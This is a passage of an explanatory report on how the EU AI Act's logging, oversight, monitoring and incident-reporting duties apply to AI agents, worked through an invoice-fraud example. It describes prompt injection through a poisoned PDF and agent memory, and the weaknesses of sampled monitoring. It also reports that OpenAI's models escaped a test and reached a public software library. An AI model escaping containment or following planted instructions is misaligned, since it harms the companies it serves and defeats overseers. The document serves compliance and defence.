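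The Act can therefore cover agents from several suppliers, but it is less suited to an agent that belongs to an outsider. Suppose an applicant's employer uses its own agent to send the payslip. The employer supplies no component of the lender's system, so Article 25 probably requires no agreement between them. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

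### What must the logs contain?

Article 12 of the Commission's published text requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match.

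The lender therefore has no list of required fields, and Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a link between a stored income and the PDF it came from. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the literal terms of the recording duty without supporting human oversight. For example, if a log entry showed only that the records agent changed an applicant's income, a reviewer could not tell whether the new figure came from a reliable source.

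A substantial modification can require a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. Maran, Gealy and Bisconti (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, identify the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a particular difficulty for agents. A chart with a moving baseline would be poor evidence of which side of the boundary an agent is on, because the baseline can move with a gradual change in behaviour and hide it.

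### What must people be able to do?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, override or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Those people must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these requirements naive because they assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Kaptein and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that having a person approve or reject a proposed action, and logging the decision, provides exactly the oversight the Act intends.

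The two views fit different kinds of work. A clerk can review one change of bank details but can't follow 100,000 agent runs a day. Even for one action, a logged approval is weak evidence of oversight if the approval request didn't include the source of the new account number.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's part:

- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
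- It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

The phrase "under its control" matters when a vendor hosts the agents, because the lender may then hold few of the logs. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, providers have a matching duty to keep the logs they control. Neither duty gives the lender access to records held by an outside platform. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short to trace a false fact that stays in an agent's memory for longer than that before the agent uses it.

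A company can have a policy without being able to prove that it works. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, the trigger for intervention and the escalation route. It also finds that companies often can't prove that their retention policies cover the AI system in question.

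If the lender is a bank, the Act may add little. It treats a financial institution's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the institution follows the internal governance rules in EU financial-services law.

Article 72 separately requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. This requirement comes closest to a duty to monitor agents as a group, but the article doesn't require anyone to review each run as it happens. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

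### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which Springlex reproduces, includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single fraudulent payment might not qualify, because harm to property must be serious.

Article 73 sets these deadlines for providers of high-risk systems:

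| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |

These are outer limits. In general, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours would count as unreachable, according to the law firm Freshfields.

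The reporting deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of the incident. In the invoice timeline, the four weeks between the payment and the supplier's complaint would not count. A company that monitors its agents badly may breach its monitoring duty, but late discovery alone doesn't make it miss a reporting deadline.

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A provider would be wise to copy a poisoned memory before removing anything from it.

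### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the regulated products in Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including the lender's credit scoring.
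- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The Council of the EU cites delays in preparing the technical standards that would help providers comply.

The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the chapter sections containing Articles 12, 14 and 26. It doesn't separately postpone Articles 72 and 73, but these cover only high-risk systems. Because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect until the new dates.

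### Duties on model developers

Duties on the developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

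OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These responsibilities cover a developer's own management of systemic risk, so they wouldn't require the developer to check each customer's invoices.

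It is less clear how the Act applies to agents that cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, replies that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, and that experts disagree about the AI Office's powers over unreleased models. Soares also reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

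### The platforms that agents act on

A platform may have the clearest record of what an agent did but no information about who or what directed it. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity's shopping agent. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under the US computer-fraud law. The ruling depended on the evidence in that case and doesn't settle who is responsible when a poisoned input makes an agent do something its user never intended.

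In November 2026, the Commission proposed rules for agents that make contracts for consumers. Consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. The proposal wouldn't help the invoice company, which is not a consumer. The proposal's confirmation rules also exclude financial services.

### Voluntary guidance for agents

Guidance written specifically for agents gives companies more practical advice, but it is not law. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists hijacked goals, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Singapore's framework for agentic AI asks organisations to decide which actions need human approval and to keep monitoring agents after deployment. National cyber agencies have also published joint guidance.

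NIST, the US standards agency, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agents. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the concept paper notes that companies' audit systems were not designed for agents that delegate to one another. It lists authentication, governance and non-repudiation (proof that prevents someone from later denying an action) as gaps.

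Industry catalogues also cover runtime monitoring, sometimes for threats other than planted instructions. *Runtime protection*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes watching agents' actions, blocking forbidden ones and alerting a person. It links this capability to only two threats, offensive output and invented facts.

### Does the necessary infrastructure exist?

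Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that regulators assume monitoring infrastructure that most companies don't have. They give three reasons:

- **Logs:** recording every model call, tool call and message becomes too expensive, and the data is spread across organisations that don't share it.
- **Computation:** a model that checks other models adds to the cost of each run. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations initially added more than 20%.
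- **Reviewers:** 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout, and many of the alerts they review are false.

Srikumar and Nguyen give no figures for storing logs, but storing text may cost little. If each of the large company's 100,000 daily runs produced 100 kilobytes of logs, six months of logs would take up about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Searching those logs and protecting the personal data in them would probably cost more.

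Many companies also don't know which agents they have. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 82% of organisations had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see what agents they had. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least half were highly confident despite having discovered unknown agents. Monitoring was largely periodic at 59% of organisations, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

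Token Security commissioned the survey and sells tools for finding and managing such agents, so it benefits from a high figure. Finding an unknown agent can also mean that a company's search works. In this survey, 65% of organisations reported an agent-related incident, compared with 47% in the Alliance's survey for Zenity, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

### Can existing security practice be extended?

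Srikumar and Nguyen propose borrowing from cybersecurity, where network teams often record only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000, and monitor the riskiest systems more closely. Anthropic reduced the extra compute needed for its classifiers to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious cases.

Sampling alone would work badly for rare attacks. If attackers hijacked 10 of a company's runs a day and the company logged one run in 1,000, it would record a hijacked run about once every 100 days. It makes more sense to match the monitoring to the risk, keeping complete logs for payments and changes to bank details and recording less for meeting summaries.

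Infosecurity Magazine describes how existing teams could divide the work. The team that manages logins would handle agents' identities, a risk owner would decide their permissions, the platform team would enforce the rules, and security operations would keep the trajectories. It suggests choosing one important action from the past week and using existing records to answer five questions:

1. Who is the agent, and who owns it?
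2. What was it allowed to do at the time?
3. Why was this action allowed?
4. What did it read before acting?
5. Can the company stop it and reconstruct what happened?

For Monday's change of account, the company could answer the first two questions from ordinary login and permission records, if each agent has its own credentials, and the third from a policy engine's log. To answer the fourth, it needs a link from the new account number back to the PDF, which an ordinary database doesn't store. Without that link, it can't fully reconstruct the fraud. The company could start by recording the source of every change to a supplier's bank details, since such changes are rare and the loss from a false one can be large.
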